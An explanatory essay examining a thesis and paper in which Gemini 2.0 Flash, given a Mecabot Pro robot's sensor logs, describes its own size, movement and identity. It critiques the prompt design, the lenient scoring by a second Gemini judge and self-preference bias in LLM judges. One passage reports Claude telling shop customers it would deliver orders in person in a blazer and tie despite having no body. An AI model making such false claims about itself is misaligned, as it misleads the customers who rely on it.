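# Can a language-model robot report its own body, and how should such reports be tested?

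## The question and the robot experiment behind it

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue a passage with likely words. A multimodal model also processes images, and some accept sound and video. Engineers have connected these models to robots, mostly so that people can give the robots orders in everyday language. A person can also ask the robot what it is, how big it is and how it moves, and the model will write an answer.

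An answer of this kind is a self-report, a statement that the model makes about itself in reply to a question. The wording alone is not enough to tell how the model arrived at it. A language-model robot is a robot whose sensor data go to a multimodal language model, whether or not the model also controls the wheels or arms. Such a robot may describe itself as a small wheeled machine about half a metre long because its sensor readings indicate this, or because many indoor robots are small wheeled machines and half a metre is a reasonable guess for their length.

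The difference matters to people who rely on the answer. A warehouse worker who asks a delivery robot whether it fits between two racks needs that robot's width, not a typical one. A nurse who asks whether a machine can get over a door sill needs to know about its wheels. A wrong answer to either question can be as fluent as a right one. Akila Kadambi, a postdoctoral fellow in psychiatry at UCLA, said in a UCLA Health news item that multimodal models "can sound experiential" but have no equivalent of the bodily signals that tell people they are uncertain or exhausted. She saw this as a particular problem when organisations use such systems in settings with real consequences. Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026), in *This One or That One?*, studied how multimodal models handle demonstratives, words like "this" and "that" whose use depends on where the speaker stands. They concluded that the models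 lack the self-other distinction and embodied cognition needed for reliable practical use.

Accuracy, plausibility and tracking the body are separate properties of a self-report. A report is accurate if it is close to the measured facts, even if it was a lucky guess. It is plausible if it would fit some robot of the same general kind, whatever this robot's actual size. It tracks the body if it changes when the body changes, in the right direction and by the right amount. Whether a report with all three properties amounts to self-knowledge is another question. Practical skill also differs from accurate reporting, because a robot may avoid a table leg while its language model misstates the robot's width, or hit the leg while the model states the width correctly.

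### What the model receives

A language model is connected to a robot's body only through software on the robot. The software reads the sensors, turns the readings into text, adds a photograph if there is a camera, and sends all this to the model, often over the internet to a company's servers. The model sends text back. Its only information about that particular body is what the software sends, and the rest, including a general idea of what robots, cars and drones are like, comes from training. A model's prior is the guess it would make from training alone, before any sensor data arrive.

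Four kinds of sensor data matter for the evidence below. Odometry is an estimate of position, orientation and speed, which a wheeled robot calculates mainly from how far its wheels have turned. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) senses motion from inside the robot, and in the experiment below it supplied linear acceleration. It registers about 9.8 metres per second squared upward even when the robot is still, because the floor holds the robot up against gravity, so the reading can be mistaken for upward movement. LiDAR uses laser light to measure the distance to surrounding objects. The camera shows what is in front of the lens, which usually doesn't include the robot itself.

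People can ask a language-model robot for its size, its form, the kind of entity it is, its way of moving, or its exact make and model. Its sensors provide better evidence for some of these facts than for others. Odometry provides good evidence about movement. For example, a machine that slides sideways without turning is unlikely to be an ordinary car. No sensor measures the body's size directly. LiDAR measures outward, so an obstacle 0.4 metres away shows only that the body ends less than 0.4 metres from the sensor on that side. A photograph contains clues to the height of the lens, and so to the height of a machine that carries its camera on top. No sensor reading contains the product name, so the language model could supply it only by matching the data to a product in its training data or by seeing a label.

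### The robot and its drive

The most direct evidence on such self-reports comes from an experiment that Iñaki Dellibarda Varela ran for his master's degree at the Center for Automation and Robotics in Madrid. His thesis, *Embodied Artificial Cognition* (Dellibarda Varela, 2025), is the fullest account and includes the prompt, the scoring instructions and the results. A shorter paper with seven co-authors, *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), covers the same work. It examines whether a model with no prior knowledge of its platform could come to recognise itself from sensor data alone.

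The robot was a Mecabot Pro, made for research by the Australian firm Roboworks. It has four wheels and can move in any direction, including sideways. It is 541 millimetres long, 581 wide and 225.5 high, weighs 10.8 kilograms and has a top speed of 1.83 metres per second. The language model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose multimodal model from Google, which the team accessed over the internet. Dellibarda Varela chose it for its ability to pick out relevant details from large, mixed datasets. Google also had a version for controlling robots, Gemini Robotics, but it was not publicly available.

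Much less reached the model than the sensors recorded.

| Sensor | What it measured | What reached the model |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders on the four wheels | Wheel rotation, at 500 lines per turn | Position, orientation and linear velocity |
| IMU | Linear acceleration on all axes | The same quantity |
| LiDAR on top of the robot, 30 m range | 529 distances in a full circle, 12 times a second | Eight distances: the nearest obstacle in each 45° sector |
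| Colour-and-depth camera, 640 × 480 pixels | A colour image, plus distances to points in it | The colour image only |

Dellibarda Varela reduced the LiDAR data because 529 distances per scan could overwhelm the model. He dropped the camera's depth data for the same reason, and because they largely repeated the LiDAR. He then rounded every number to one decimal place, so positions in metres were recorded in steps of ten centimetres, on a robot less than 23 centimetres high, and speeds below five centimetres per second became zero. These numbers would be too coarse for a person to measure a body of this size, even with a clever method for deriving body dimensions from obstacle distances.

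The robot drove through a robotics laboratory for three and a half minutes without human help. It was guided by software for simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which builds a map of a place while working out where the robot is on it. The language model did not steer the robot; it only read the logged data and wrote descriptions. The phrase "Model–Driven Robots" in the paper's title and the paper's mentions of active exploration could suggest otherwise. The model could not make the robot try a sideways step to find out whether its body was capable of one, or move it slowly towards a wall to learn where the body ended.

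The model may not have read the log live. In the thesis, Dellibarda Varela says the experiments differed in how he processed the collected data before sending them to the model. One answer from a later test without camera images is numbered 291 out of 657, and the main run also had 657 observations. Two separate drives would be unlikely to produce the same count, so he probably gave the model one recording more than once, with parts left out. This is a good way to compare conditions because the route stays the same.

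Dellibarda Varela also repeated the tests with a person steering the robot by hand along a similar path, again for about three and a half minutes, and obtained very similar scores. He takes this as a sign that the findings are robust and general. The match does show that they hold when the driver changes. However, the model did not control the robot's movements in either run, and the robot and laboratory were the same, so the repeat does not show how the answers would change if the model were in control, or if the robot or building were different.

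### What the prompt asked for

With each batch of data, the model received the same instructions of roughly 500 words. They begin by telling it that it is "a new existing being in a dynamic environment" and that its main objective is to find out what it is. It has to determine its dimensions, its type of movement, what type of individual it is, and what it can see in the picture, if there is one.

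Dellibarda Varela wanted the model to work out from the data that it was a robot, so he kept robotics vocabulary out of the prompt. He called the sensors "sources of information", the LiDAR data "proximity to obstacles" and the IMU data "acceleration", and he listed the encoder data as position, orientation and velocity. The word "robot" does not appear in the instructions as printed in the thesis. However, the prompt does mention a camera and places it on top of the model's "physical structure", which is a hint about the body. In a passage partly in capital letters, he also told the model that the photograph shows its surroundings and that it is the individual taking the picture, so the model did not have to infer this.

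The prompt then specifies a short structured reply with one field for each of the four answers, and with the dimensions given as height × length × depth in metres. The methods chapter of the thesis gives a different order, length × height × width, a difference to keep in mind when reading any average of the three numbers.

To show the format, the prompt includes a sample reply from a flying blue whale that measures 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 metres and sees a red car parked on the street. Dellibarda Varela made the sample absurd on purpose. A realistic one, such as a robot in a laboratory, might have revealed the answer, and a model that described itself as a whale would have shown that it was copying. None of the absurd details appeared in the final results. The test works well for the kind of entity and the red car but less well for size, because the sample's dimensions, though absurd for a whale,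 are ordinary for a small robot.

The rules at the end of the prompt shape the answers most. The model must use only the current data and its previous summary, and it must maintain continuity with what went before. It may never answer "unknown" or anything similar, however scarce the data, and the prompt states this ban twice. Dellibarda Varela explains in the thesis that a model allowed to say "unknown" could have used missing data as an excuse not to draw conclusions from the data it had. The ban is a sensible way to draw out guesses, but it also rules out the reply that a careful user might most want from a robot that cannot measure itself. A definite figure in the output therefore does not show that the model had grounds for it. The same rule also requires the model to refine its answer with time and observations, so some of the growing detail in the later descriptions may come from following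 instructions.

The model's only memory between replies was a running summary. Each answer combined the model's earlier estimates with the new data, and went into the next prompt as the record of its "past thoughts and estimates". The model was instructed to give this record and the new readings equal weight. The answers in a run of 657 are therefore successive revisions rather than separate attempts to identify the robot.

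### The scores, and one run out of 141

A second copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the answers. This is the arrangement known as an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output against a written scale, here from 0 to 5 for each of the four fields. The judge, unlike the model under test, knew what the robot was. Over the main run, with all sensors and the running summary available, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report these averages:

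| What the model described | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Identity (the kind of entity) | 3.27 |
| Size | 3.14 |
| Movement | 3.37 |
| Environment | 2.59 |

The identity answers changed most visibly. At the first observation, the model described itself as a "static sensing unit", and the judge gave it 0. By observation 559, it described itself as a "Mobile indoor robot designed for autonomous navigation" that used proximity sensors to avoid obstacles and worked in a place such as a gym or warehouse. The description of the machine was correct but incomplete, and the location was wrong, since the robot was in a robotics laboratory. The model never named the Mecabot Pro, which was required for a 5 on identity.

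The average identity score of 3.27 is hard to reconcile with the two accounts, which both describe the score as rising steadily and quickly settling at around 4. If all 657 answers had scored 4, the total would have been about 480 points higher than that average implies. Even if the first hundred answers had all scored 0, they would account for only 400 of those points, so a fair number of later answers must have scored 3 or less. The robot's answers therefore progressed toward "mobile indoor robot" less steadily than the two quoted answers suggest.

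Movement scores levelled off after about a hundred observations. The sample answer for movement, from observation 636, describes slight adjustments of position "to maintain balance" and to use obstacle-avoidance routines. The paper presents it as an example of robust inference about motion. Avoiding obstacles fits what the robot was doing, but maintaining balance doesn't, because a flat machine on four wheels is already stable. The answer also leaves out the wheels and the sideways motion, the two most distinctive features of how a Mecabot moves.

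Size scores stayed close to 3 nearly throughout, although the average estimate missed each of the robot's three dimensions by more than 40 per cent. Environment scores fluctuated without a trend. Dellibarda Varela's explanation is that each description of the scene depended only on the current photograph, so the running summary could not improve it.

All these numbers come from a single run. Dellibarda Varela writes that he carried out 141 trials under the same conditions and chose one of the most representative for the thesis. The results chapter gives no average over the 141 trials and no measure of how much they differed, so readers can't check whether the chosen run is representative. The spread between runs is especially important in this design because a chain of answers that starts with a different first guess may well reach a different final answer.

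The budget in the thesis makes it even less clear what the other 140 runs were like. It lists 19,352,391 tokens of Gemini use (a token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit by which providers bill). If all 141 runs had 657 observations each, that would be about 209 tokens per observation, but the fixed instructions alone take up more than twice as many. Either the budget covers only part of the use, or most of the runs were much shorter than the published one.

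The figures for the printed run are also inconsistent. Both accounts give a sampling rate of 1 hertz, or one sample per second, so a drive of three and a half minutes should yield about 210 observations. The run has 657, a little over three per second. Readings from different sensors may have gone to the model as separate observations. This would fit the prompt's warning that the sources of information "are activated at different times" and that some data may be missing, as well as the reference in the judge's instructions to empty values due to different sampling rates. If that happened, many of the 657 answers were based on only some of the sensors plus the running summary, and "all sensors available" describes the run as a whole better than it describes any one answer. The reported sampling rate or drive length could also be wrong.

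### From self-awareness to self-recognition

The subtitle of the September 2025 thesis describes it as an evaluation of "self-awareness", which Dellibarda Varela defines as an individual's capacity to represent and understand itself "as the subject of experience and action". He concludes in the abstract that multimodal models with suitable sensory information "exhibit emergent Self-Awareness", and in the discussion he places the system at least level with a four-year-old child.

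The paper also first came out in 2025, but its current text is a revision. A footnote records that Manuel Cebrian, one of the two supervisors, died on 31 March 2026, so the revision must date from after his death. The title now uses the term "self-recognition", which Dellibarda Varela and colleagues define as the ability to maintain an internal representation of one's own body within the environment. They treat it as a foundation for the "minimal self", a basic bodily sense of selfhood that comes before any reflection. They now present self-awareness as a future prospect, with higher forms of it that "may eventually emerge" from self-recognition.

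The new wording changes the interpretation of some of the same scores. In the thesis, a high score for describing the surroundings "also signifies Self-Awareness". In the corresponding sentence of the revision, it signifies an understanding of how the environment and the entity influence each other. A few pages later, the revision narrows the meaning again, to the layout of the scene and the objects in it, and excludes reasoning about interaction. This last interpretation fits the task best, since the prompt was only to describe the visual information in the picture.

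The revised paper changes the vocabulary inconsistently. The caption above the main scores still refers to "four self-awareness dimensions", and the introduction still ends with progress "toward genuinely self-aware artificial systems". The evidence for the main run is the same in the thesis and the revised paper, including the robot, the 657 observations, the quoted answers and the four averages to two decimal places.

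## How accurate the reported size and form are

The size answers are the easiest part of the Madrid experiment to check, because each is three numbers and the robot's real dimensions are on record. The error can be given as a percentage of the real dimension, so a robot that is 500 millimetres long and reports 400 is off by 20 per cent. Plausibility is a much looser standard than accuracy. Indoor robots range from flat vacuum cleaners to machines as tall as a person, so an estimate can be off by half and still match some robot on the market.

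With all sensors and the running summary available, the model's average estimate compares with the robot as follows:

| | Length | Height | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real size (mm) | 541 | 225.5 | 581 |
| Average estimate (mm) | 240 | 340 | 340 |
| Reported error | 55.6% | 50.7% | 41.4% |

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues note that the length and width are too small and the height too large, and that all the estimates "remain plausible for a mobile robot". Both remarks are correct, but the errors would matter to anyone using the figures. A worker who trusted the reported width could send the robot into a 40-centimetre gap that is 18 centimetres too narrow for it. If the three numbers are labelled correctly, the estimated shape is also wrong. The real robot is low and broad, with a height less than half its length, while the estimated one is taller than it is long.

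It is unclear how much the individual answers varied, because Dellibarda Varela gives the averages as 240.0 ± 0.10, 340.0 ± 0.08 and 340.0 ± 0.08 millimetres without explaining the ± figures. If they are a spread in millimetres, the model gave practically the same size 657 times, and the instruction to refine its answers had no effect on its size estimate. If they are in metres, the answers typically varied by eight to ten centimetres, which is large for estimates of 24 and 34 centimetres. The errors compare one average estimate with the robot, whereas the size score of 3.14 is an average of 657 separate marks. Answers that were far too large half the time and far too small the other half could therefore produce a good average estimate but poor marks throughout.

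### What the size score rewards

The judge received the robot's real dimensions and a description of what each score requires. For size, the scale runs like this:

| Score | Requirement | Example in the judge's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No estimate | "Unknown" |
| 1 | An estimate that makes no sense for this robot | 100 × 100 × 100 metres |
| 2 | A vague answer that could fit many kinds of entity | "Small", or about 1 metre |
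| 3 | A figure in metres that could suit a physical object but is imprecise or inconsistent | 1 × 0.2 × 2 |
| 4 | Three dimensions that are plausible for a mobile robot but contain significant errors | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5, or about half a cubic metre |
| 5 | Dimensions very close to those of the Mecabot Pro | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 |

Only the top score requires accuracy. The description of level 4 includes the condition that the estimate "does not match the dimensions of the Mecabot Pro model", and its third example is half a cubic metre. A box with the robot's real dimensions has a volume of 0.071 cubic metres, so an answer about seven times that size can earn four points out of five.

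The prompt did not allow "unknown" and required three numbers in metres, which rules out most answers that would score 0 or 2. Answers that follow this format and aren't absurd therefore start at about 3, so the average of 3.14 is near the lower end of what they could receive.

That average is also hard to explain from the scale. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues call the estimates plausible for a mobile robot, which is the main condition for a 4, yet the judge mostly gave 3. Perhaps it applied the scale more strictly than the wording suggests, or perhaps many individual answers had stranger proportions than the answers did on average. For size, the judge had to draw the line between dimensions that are "unrealistic for a mobile robot" (level 3) and proportions that are "slightly exaggerated" (level 4), although the revised paper describes the conditions for the different scores as mutually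 exclusive.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues defend this kind of scoring by comparing it with psychometrics, the measurement of psychological traits, where "latent constructs are operationalized through structured judgment rather than direct measurement". A latent construct is a property such as anxiety, which researchers infer from behaviour because they can't measure it directly. On this view, the robot's answer about its size is evidence of something that, unlike length, can't be measured directly. The instructions for level 4 accordingly mention "an understanding of the concept of a robot's size".

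There is a reasonable case for a lenient scale, because the data are too coarse for the model to be right to the millimetre. A scale that accepted only precise answers would give the same mark to an estimate of 24 centimetres and an estimate of 100 metres. But the comparison with psychometrics fits size badly, because a robot's length is not latent and can be measured with a tape. The model also had general knowledge about the size of robots before the drive began, so once it has classified itself as an indoor robot, it can give a plausible size without using another sensor reading.

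### Checking the score against the errors

If plausibility were a good stand-in for accuracy, size scores should rise when errors fall. The published averages can be used to check this, though neither the thesis nor the paper does so.

In another test, Dellibarda Varela withheld the odometry data. The model's average estimates became 500 millimetres for length, 600 for height and 400 for width, with errors of 7.6, 166.1 and 31.2 per cent respectively. The robot's real height is under 230 millimetres. The size score rose from 3.14 to 3.98. Dellibarda Varela concludes that the size estimates became far more accurate with less data to interpret, and calls the results for length and width "outstanding", while acknowledging that the height error tripled. However, the average error across the three dimensions rose from about 49 per cent to 68 per cent.

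The comparison depends on how error is measured. In percentage terms, the estimate without odometry was clearly worse, but percentages weigh heavily against overestimates of a small dimension, and height is the robot's smallest. In millimetres, the estimate was slightly better, with the average error falling from 219 to 199. Neither result matches a gain of more than 0.8 points on a five-point scale. A more likely explanation for the gain is that a box of 50 × 60 × 40 centimetres looks more like a typical service robot than one of 24 × 34 × 34.

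The prompt's sample reply describes a flying blue whale 0.30 metres high, 0.40 long and 0.45 wide. A model that ignored every sensor and copied those numbers would get this robot's height wrong by 33 per cent, its length by 26 and its width by 23, an average of about 27 per cent. Copying would therefore have been much more accurate than the published estimate, which is based on all the sensors and 657 observations and has an average error of 49 per cent.

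The copied sample would probably also have earned a 4, since a mobile robot could plausibly be 30 centimetres high, 40 long and 45 wide. This is uncertain because the judge gave about 3 to answers whose average size was only somewhat smaller. The sample's score is still a useful baseline, because an answer can earn it without containing any information about this body. An estimate that scores no better gives no evidence that the sensors helped with size.

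The sample may have influenced the model's estimates, but the model did not copy it outright, or its average would have been the same. The three numbers in the average estimate are 20, 15 and 24 per cent below the whale's, respectively. The model could have started from the sample and adjusted it downwards, or it could have guessed figures for a small robot.

### Which number is the height?

The comparison with the whale depends on the published averages being labelled correctly, and there is reason to doubt that they are. Height comes first in both the prompt and the judge's instructions, which state that "the vast majority" of answers will follow this order. In the results, Dellibarda Varela and the paper both label the averages length, height and width, but the captions in both accounts put height first.

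He may have reordered the numbers correctly when he compiled the results. But if he left them in place and only changed the labels, 240 millimetres was the model's figure for height, not length. The errors would then be about 6 per cent for height, 37 for length and 41 for width, an average of 28 per cent instead of 49. The model would also have described a low machine with a square base, which is much closer to a Mecabot, instead of a block that is taller than it is long.

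The table sets out what each order implies. Its last comparison uses volume, since multiplying three dimensions gives the same result in any order.

| Estimate, in the published order of numbers (mm) | Average error if length comes first | Average error if height comes first | Volume compared with the robot's | Average size score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sensors: 240, 340, 340 | 49% | 28% | 39% | 3.14 |
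| No odometry: 500, 600, 400 | 68% | 55% | 169% | 3.98 |
| Copied whale: 300, 400, 450 | Not applicable | 27% | 76% | None |

If height comes first, the model did almost exactly as well as a copy of the whale sample, with 28 per cent against 27. That is much better for the model than the result under the published labels, but the model still does not beat an answer that uses no data. In either order, the copied sample comes closest to the robot's volume.

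The odd result for odometry becomes stronger with height first. The average error without odometry is then nearly double the error with it, and the average miss grows from 152 to 172 millimetres. The excellent length estimate of 500 millimetres is lost, because that number becomes a height more than twice the real one. The new length estimate of 600 millimetres is still fairly good, with an error of 11 per cent.

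The judge may have had trouble with the order of the dimensions too. Its instructions for level 4 mention length × height × width in one sentence and height × length × depth in the next. If length comes first, one of the examples there, 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5, describes a flat machine much like the Mecabot Pro, with an average error of 18 per cent. If height comes first, it describes a narrow tower, and the average error is 96 per cent.

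*Mecabot User Manual* (Hercz and Liu, 2023) gives the Mecabot Pro's dimensions as 541 × 225.5 × 581 millimetres without labelling them. For the basic Mecabot and the Mecabot Plus, it puts the smallest number last, where one would expect the height, but for the Pro the smallest number is in the middle. The thesis almost certainly assigns the Pro's dimensions correctly, because a height of 225.5 millimetres fits among the last figures for the three sister models, which are 153, 248 and 203 millimetres. The order of the model's estimates is less certain. The raw answers are needed to determine which order Dellibarda Varela used, and he states that the project's data are in a public repository.

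### Form, and a top mark out of reach

The prompt did not ask the model to describe the robot's shape, so the reported form has to be inferred from the proportions of the model's size answers and the kind of entity it named. The identity scale rates the kind of entity, and its top mark is strict, unlike the size scale's lenient fourth mark.

On that scale, an answer such as "a plant" or "an airplane" earns 0, "an object" 1, "a vehicle" 2 and "a robot" 3. To earn a 4, the answer must describe a mobile robot with relevant details, such as wheels, sensors or a design for indoor use. A 5 requires the name Mecabot Pro, which the model could not learn from its sensors. The example answer for a 5 also names the manufacturer, "as described in the experiment's documentation", but the model did not have that documentation.

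In practice, then, the identity scale ends at 4, so the average of 3.27 understates how well the model did with the data it had. "Mobile indoor robot" correctly describes the machine, while a height that is off by half is wrong. A 4 for identity is therefore a very different achievement from a 4 for size.

However, a model can give the details that raise an identity answer from 3 to 4 without inferring anything about its body. The prompt included the facts that the model had a camera on top and received its distance to obstacles, so an answer that mentions proximity sensors repeats information from the prompt. The photographs showed that it was indoors. Of the scale's three example details, only wheels would require an inference about the body. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues write that the model identified itself as a small, wheeled indoor robot under suitable conditions, but the answers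 they quote from the main run do not mention wheels.

The other two scales measure less about the body than their names suggest. The movement score rises as an answer adds direction and speed, then adjustments to obstacles, then references to the sensor data and the purpose of the journey. The judge knew that the robot had four wheels and could move in any direction, but no score depends on recognising either fact. A model could therefore score highly with a description that fits almost any vehicle avoiding obstacles.

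The environment scale's examples for scores of 4 and 5 both describe the Mecabot Pro itself in the foreground, with a person holding a laptop nearby. This is the view of someone standing in front of the robot. The robot's camera faced away from it, so a correct description would leave out the robot, which both examples include. This may help explain why environment had the lowest average.

### Gemini as the judge of Gemini

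Gemini 2.0 Flash marked its own answers on all four scales. Dellibarda Varela argues that an LLM judge can mark thousands of answers cheaply and consistently and avoids some of the biases of human markers, and cites earlier research in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The revised paper adds that the judge took no part in generating the answers and used the same scales in every condition, so that scores are comparable.

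These are good reasons to use an LLM judge for long free-text descriptions, but weaker reasons to trust this one. The 80 per cent figure is for a different model and task, and neither description of the scoring method mentions people marking a sample of answers as a check. Dellibarda Varela also values LLM judges' ability to justify their marks, but he instructs the judge to return only a single whole number. The size instructions mislabel the answer to be marked as "Movement description", and nobody can trace the effect of this mistake without the judge's reasons.

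The best-known worry about a model that marks its own work is self-preference bias, a tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality deserves. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested twelve models as judges on coding problems and on instructions such as "no commas", where a program could establish the right verdict. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it passed its own failed outputs by the rate at which it passed failed outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

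On the coding problems, most judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest, at about 20, even though it was also the most accurate judge. On the simpler instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant. Pombal and colleagues also found that the bias was about as strong when judges gave a numerical score to a single output, as the Madrid judge did. Clear criteria and a fixed scale are therefore not enough to remove it. A panel of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

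It is uncertain how far this applies to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not among the twelve models. The most closely related were three models from Gemma, Google's open family based on Gemini research. On the coding problems, the smallest had a ratio of 1.54, but the two larger ones had ratios of 0.97 and 1.03, indistinguishable from no bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) likewise reports that larger models tend to show less self-preference, across models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

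It is impossible to tell from the Madrid scores whether the bias was present, because every answer came from Gemini. Adding answers from other models would only partly help. If a judge then scored Gemini's answers higher, those answers might actually be better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) treats this ambiguity as the central difficulty in measuring the bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that without an independent measure of quality, such as human scores, researchers may mistake other models' worse performance for self-bias. The robot's dimensions already provide an independent measure for size, but people would have to mark some of the answers about identity and environment.

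Some evidence also favours the judge. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the correct answers to reading-comprehension questions and asked them to mark short answers. They found that the models did not favour their own answers. Judges did particularly well on numbers, and the best judge's verdicts had an average correlation of 0.85 with human ones, based on 1,288 answers. The Madrid judge also had the correct dimensions and marked numbers, so crude favouritism is least likely for size.

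But the judges that Ho and colleagues tested only had to decide whether an answer matched the correct one. In Madrid, that decision separates a 5 from the lower scores. Most of the change in the size scores was between 3 and 4, and the difference between those two scores is whether the numbers suit a mobile robot in general. The correct answer helps little with that, so the judge had to rely on its own standard for a typical robot.

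This creates a problem even if the judge does not favour its own writing. If Gemini has learned in training that indoor robots are about half a metre long, it will tend to estimate half a metre when its data are poor, and a second copy of Gemini will tend to rate that estimate as plausible. The estimate and the score then come from the same prior, so their agreement adds no evidence about the robot's actual size.

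Length may have similarly affected the identity scores. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) cites earlier work in which LLM judges tended to favour long sentences, and the model's identity answers grew from three words to a sentence of about thirty. Most of the rise in score was surely deserved, because only the later answer is correct. A human marker, or a judge from another model family, could have helped to establish how much of the rest came from added length.

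## Whether the description depends on the actual body

A report tracks the body if it would have changed to match had the body been different. If a robot correctly reports a width of 58 centimetres but would also have reported 58 at a width of 40 or 90, its report does not track its width.

The slope of reported size on real size is a simple measure of tracking. With two robots, it is the difference between their reports divided by the difference between their real sizes. With more robots, it is the slope of the line that best fits all the points. A slope of 1 means full tracking, because each extra centimetre of real size adds a centimetre to the report, and a slope of 0 means no tracking. If a robot 0.3 metres wide reports 0.45 metres and a robot 0.9 metres wide reports 0.50, the reports differ by 0.05 metres and the robots by 0.6, so the slope is about 0.08.

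A model would produce exactly these two reports if it took a weighted average of the real width and a fixed guess of 46 centimetres, with only 8 per cent of the weight on the real width. This may be sensible when the evidence is poor, because an estimate close to the typical value then usually has a smaller error than one that follows every noisy reading. A low slope means that the report contains little information about this particular body, but it does not prove that the model reasoned badly.

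A report can also track the body without being accurate. A model that always adds 20 centimetres to the real width has a slope of 1 and is never right, but anyone who noticed the pattern could correct it. If a model always halves the width, the slope is only 0.5 even though the proportions between robots are exactly right, so the individual points are worth checking as well as the slope.

The hard case is a correct answer that does not depend on the robot's actual body. Suppose a model says that every indoor robot is 55 centimetres wide. On the Mecabot Pro, its answer would be within 6 per cent of the real width, whereas Gemini's average estimate was off by 41 per cent. Repeating the question would not expose the problem, because the model would give the same answer each time. The problem would show only when the model was asked about a robot of a different width.

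A single slope also may not show whether a model's reports track its individual body or only its type of robot. A model might infer its type from its sensors and report a typical size for that type. Across a robot vacuum cleaner, a delivery robot and a humanoid, its reports would rise with real size and the slope would be high. But it would report the same width for two delivery robots that are 50 and 70 centimetres wide, so a warehouse worker couldn't use the report to tell whether a particular one fits between two racks.

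### Sensors, prompt, prior and documents

A correct answer about the body can depend on the sensors, the prompt, the model's prior or a document such as a manual.

| Source | How it could lead to a correct width | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The robot touches both sides of a gap whose width the LiDAR measures | A different body, or faulty readings |
| Prompt | The instructions mention a machine half a metre wide | Different wording |
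| Prior | Most indoor robots are about this wide | A different model, or a different guess about the kind of machine |
| Documents | The manual gives the width | A different file, even if the body stays the same |

In Madrid, the model had no manual or design file. Its training data may have included the Mecabot's specifications, but it never named the product. This leaves the sensors, the prompt and the prior as likely sources of its answers.

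A model can make detailed first-person claims about its body even when it has none. *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office. At one point Claude told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Claude had no body and no sensor readings that could have suggested this, so the claim must have come from its training and the text of its conversations. This one case does not establish how often models make such claims.

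### What the Madrid sensors could reveal about size

Of the sensors on the Madrid robot, the LiDAR comes closest to measuring width, because it measures the gaps that the robot passes through. Suppose that the robot is in a doorway and that a LiDAR at its centre reads 0.4 metres on each side. The doorway is 0.8 metres wide, so the robot must be narrower than that to fit. A Mecabot Pro would have about 11 centimetres to spare on each side, but a robot only 0.3 metres wide would produce the same readings. The LiDAR therefore sets an upper limit on the robot's width but no lower limit.

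Even the upper limit is loose in the data the model received. Dellibarda Varela writes in the thesis that he rounded the numbers to one decimal place, while the revised paper describes them as truncated. A value of 0.4 could therefore mean up to 0.45 metres if rounded, which allows a doorway of 0.9 metres, or almost 0.5 if truncated, which allows nearly a full metre. The prompt also doesn't specify where the distances start. It describes them as distances to the nearest body in eight regions around the model, which could equally mean distances from its outer surface, and those would contain no information about its size.

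A longer drive through narrower gaps would lower the limit, but the robot's navigation software steers it away from obstacles, and the distance from its centre to a wall doesn't reveal its width. For example, a robot 58 centimetres wide that keeps 10 centimetres clear of walls and one 38 centimetres wide that keeps 20 centimetres clear both have their centres 39 centimetres from the wall. Touching a wall would reveal the width, because the LiDAR reading at that moment is half the robot's width, but a robot that drives well never touches one.

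Wheel speeds would have been better evidence, but the model didn't receive them. When a simple robot with two driven wheels turns, the distance between the wheels equals the difference in their speeds divided by the rate of turning. If the right wheel moves 0.1 metres per second faster than the left and a separate sensor shows that the robot is turning at 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per second, the wheels are 0.5 metres apart. The calculation for a four-wheeled robot that can move sideways is more complicated, but it also relates wheel speeds to wheel spacing. The Madrid model received only position, orientation and velocity, which the robot's software had already calculated using the wheel spacing. The spacing cannot be recovered from those results.

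The model could in principle have estimated its height quite well from a photograph and some knowledge of furniture, because the camera sat at the top of the robot and the prompt included this fact. If a camera points straight ahead, the horizon in the photograph crosses every object at the height of the lens. For example, if the horizon crosses a 75-centimetre table a third of the way up, the lens is 25 centimetres above the floor, which is close to the Mecabot Pro's actual height of 22.5 centimetres. The model had no comparable evidence for its length or width.

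The published estimates give mixed evidence on whether the model used the photographs. If its first number was really the height, height was by far its most accurate dimension, as one would expect if it had used them. But when Dellibarda Varela withheld the odometry, the height estimate rose by 260 millimetres, whichever order of the numbers is right. The robot was the same and the photographs were still available, so an estimate based mainly on them should have changed much less. The height figure therefore probably came from somewhere else.

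### Hints in the prompt

A reader who saw only the instructions might well guess that they were meant for a robot or a drone, even without the word "robot". The prompt gives the model's orientation as a quaternion, four numbers that engineers use to describe how an object is turned in three dimensions. It also gives distances to obstacles in eight regions that make up a full circle. It mentions a camera attached to the top of "your physical structure", and near the end it includes the sentence "You are an autonomous entity."

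The first answer in the main run fits this explanation. "Static sensing unit" already describes a device with sensors, but the judge scored the answer 0. The rise in the identity score therefore makes it look as if the model had started with no idea of what it was.

Some hints are hard to avoid, since the model can't interpret a list of numbers without knowing what they stand for. A run with the full prompt and no sensor data would have shown how much the hints contributed, but Dellibarda Varela does not report one. His ablations removed one input at a time, but they can't separate the effect of the hints from that of the sensor data, because he also deleted the references to the missing sensor from the prompt. When he removed the camera, the model therefore lost the photographs and, presumably, the sentence about its physical structure. Either loss could have contributed to its mistaking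 itself for a drone.

These hints are about the kind of entity and contain nothing about its size. The only dimensions in the prompt are those of the whale in the sample reply.

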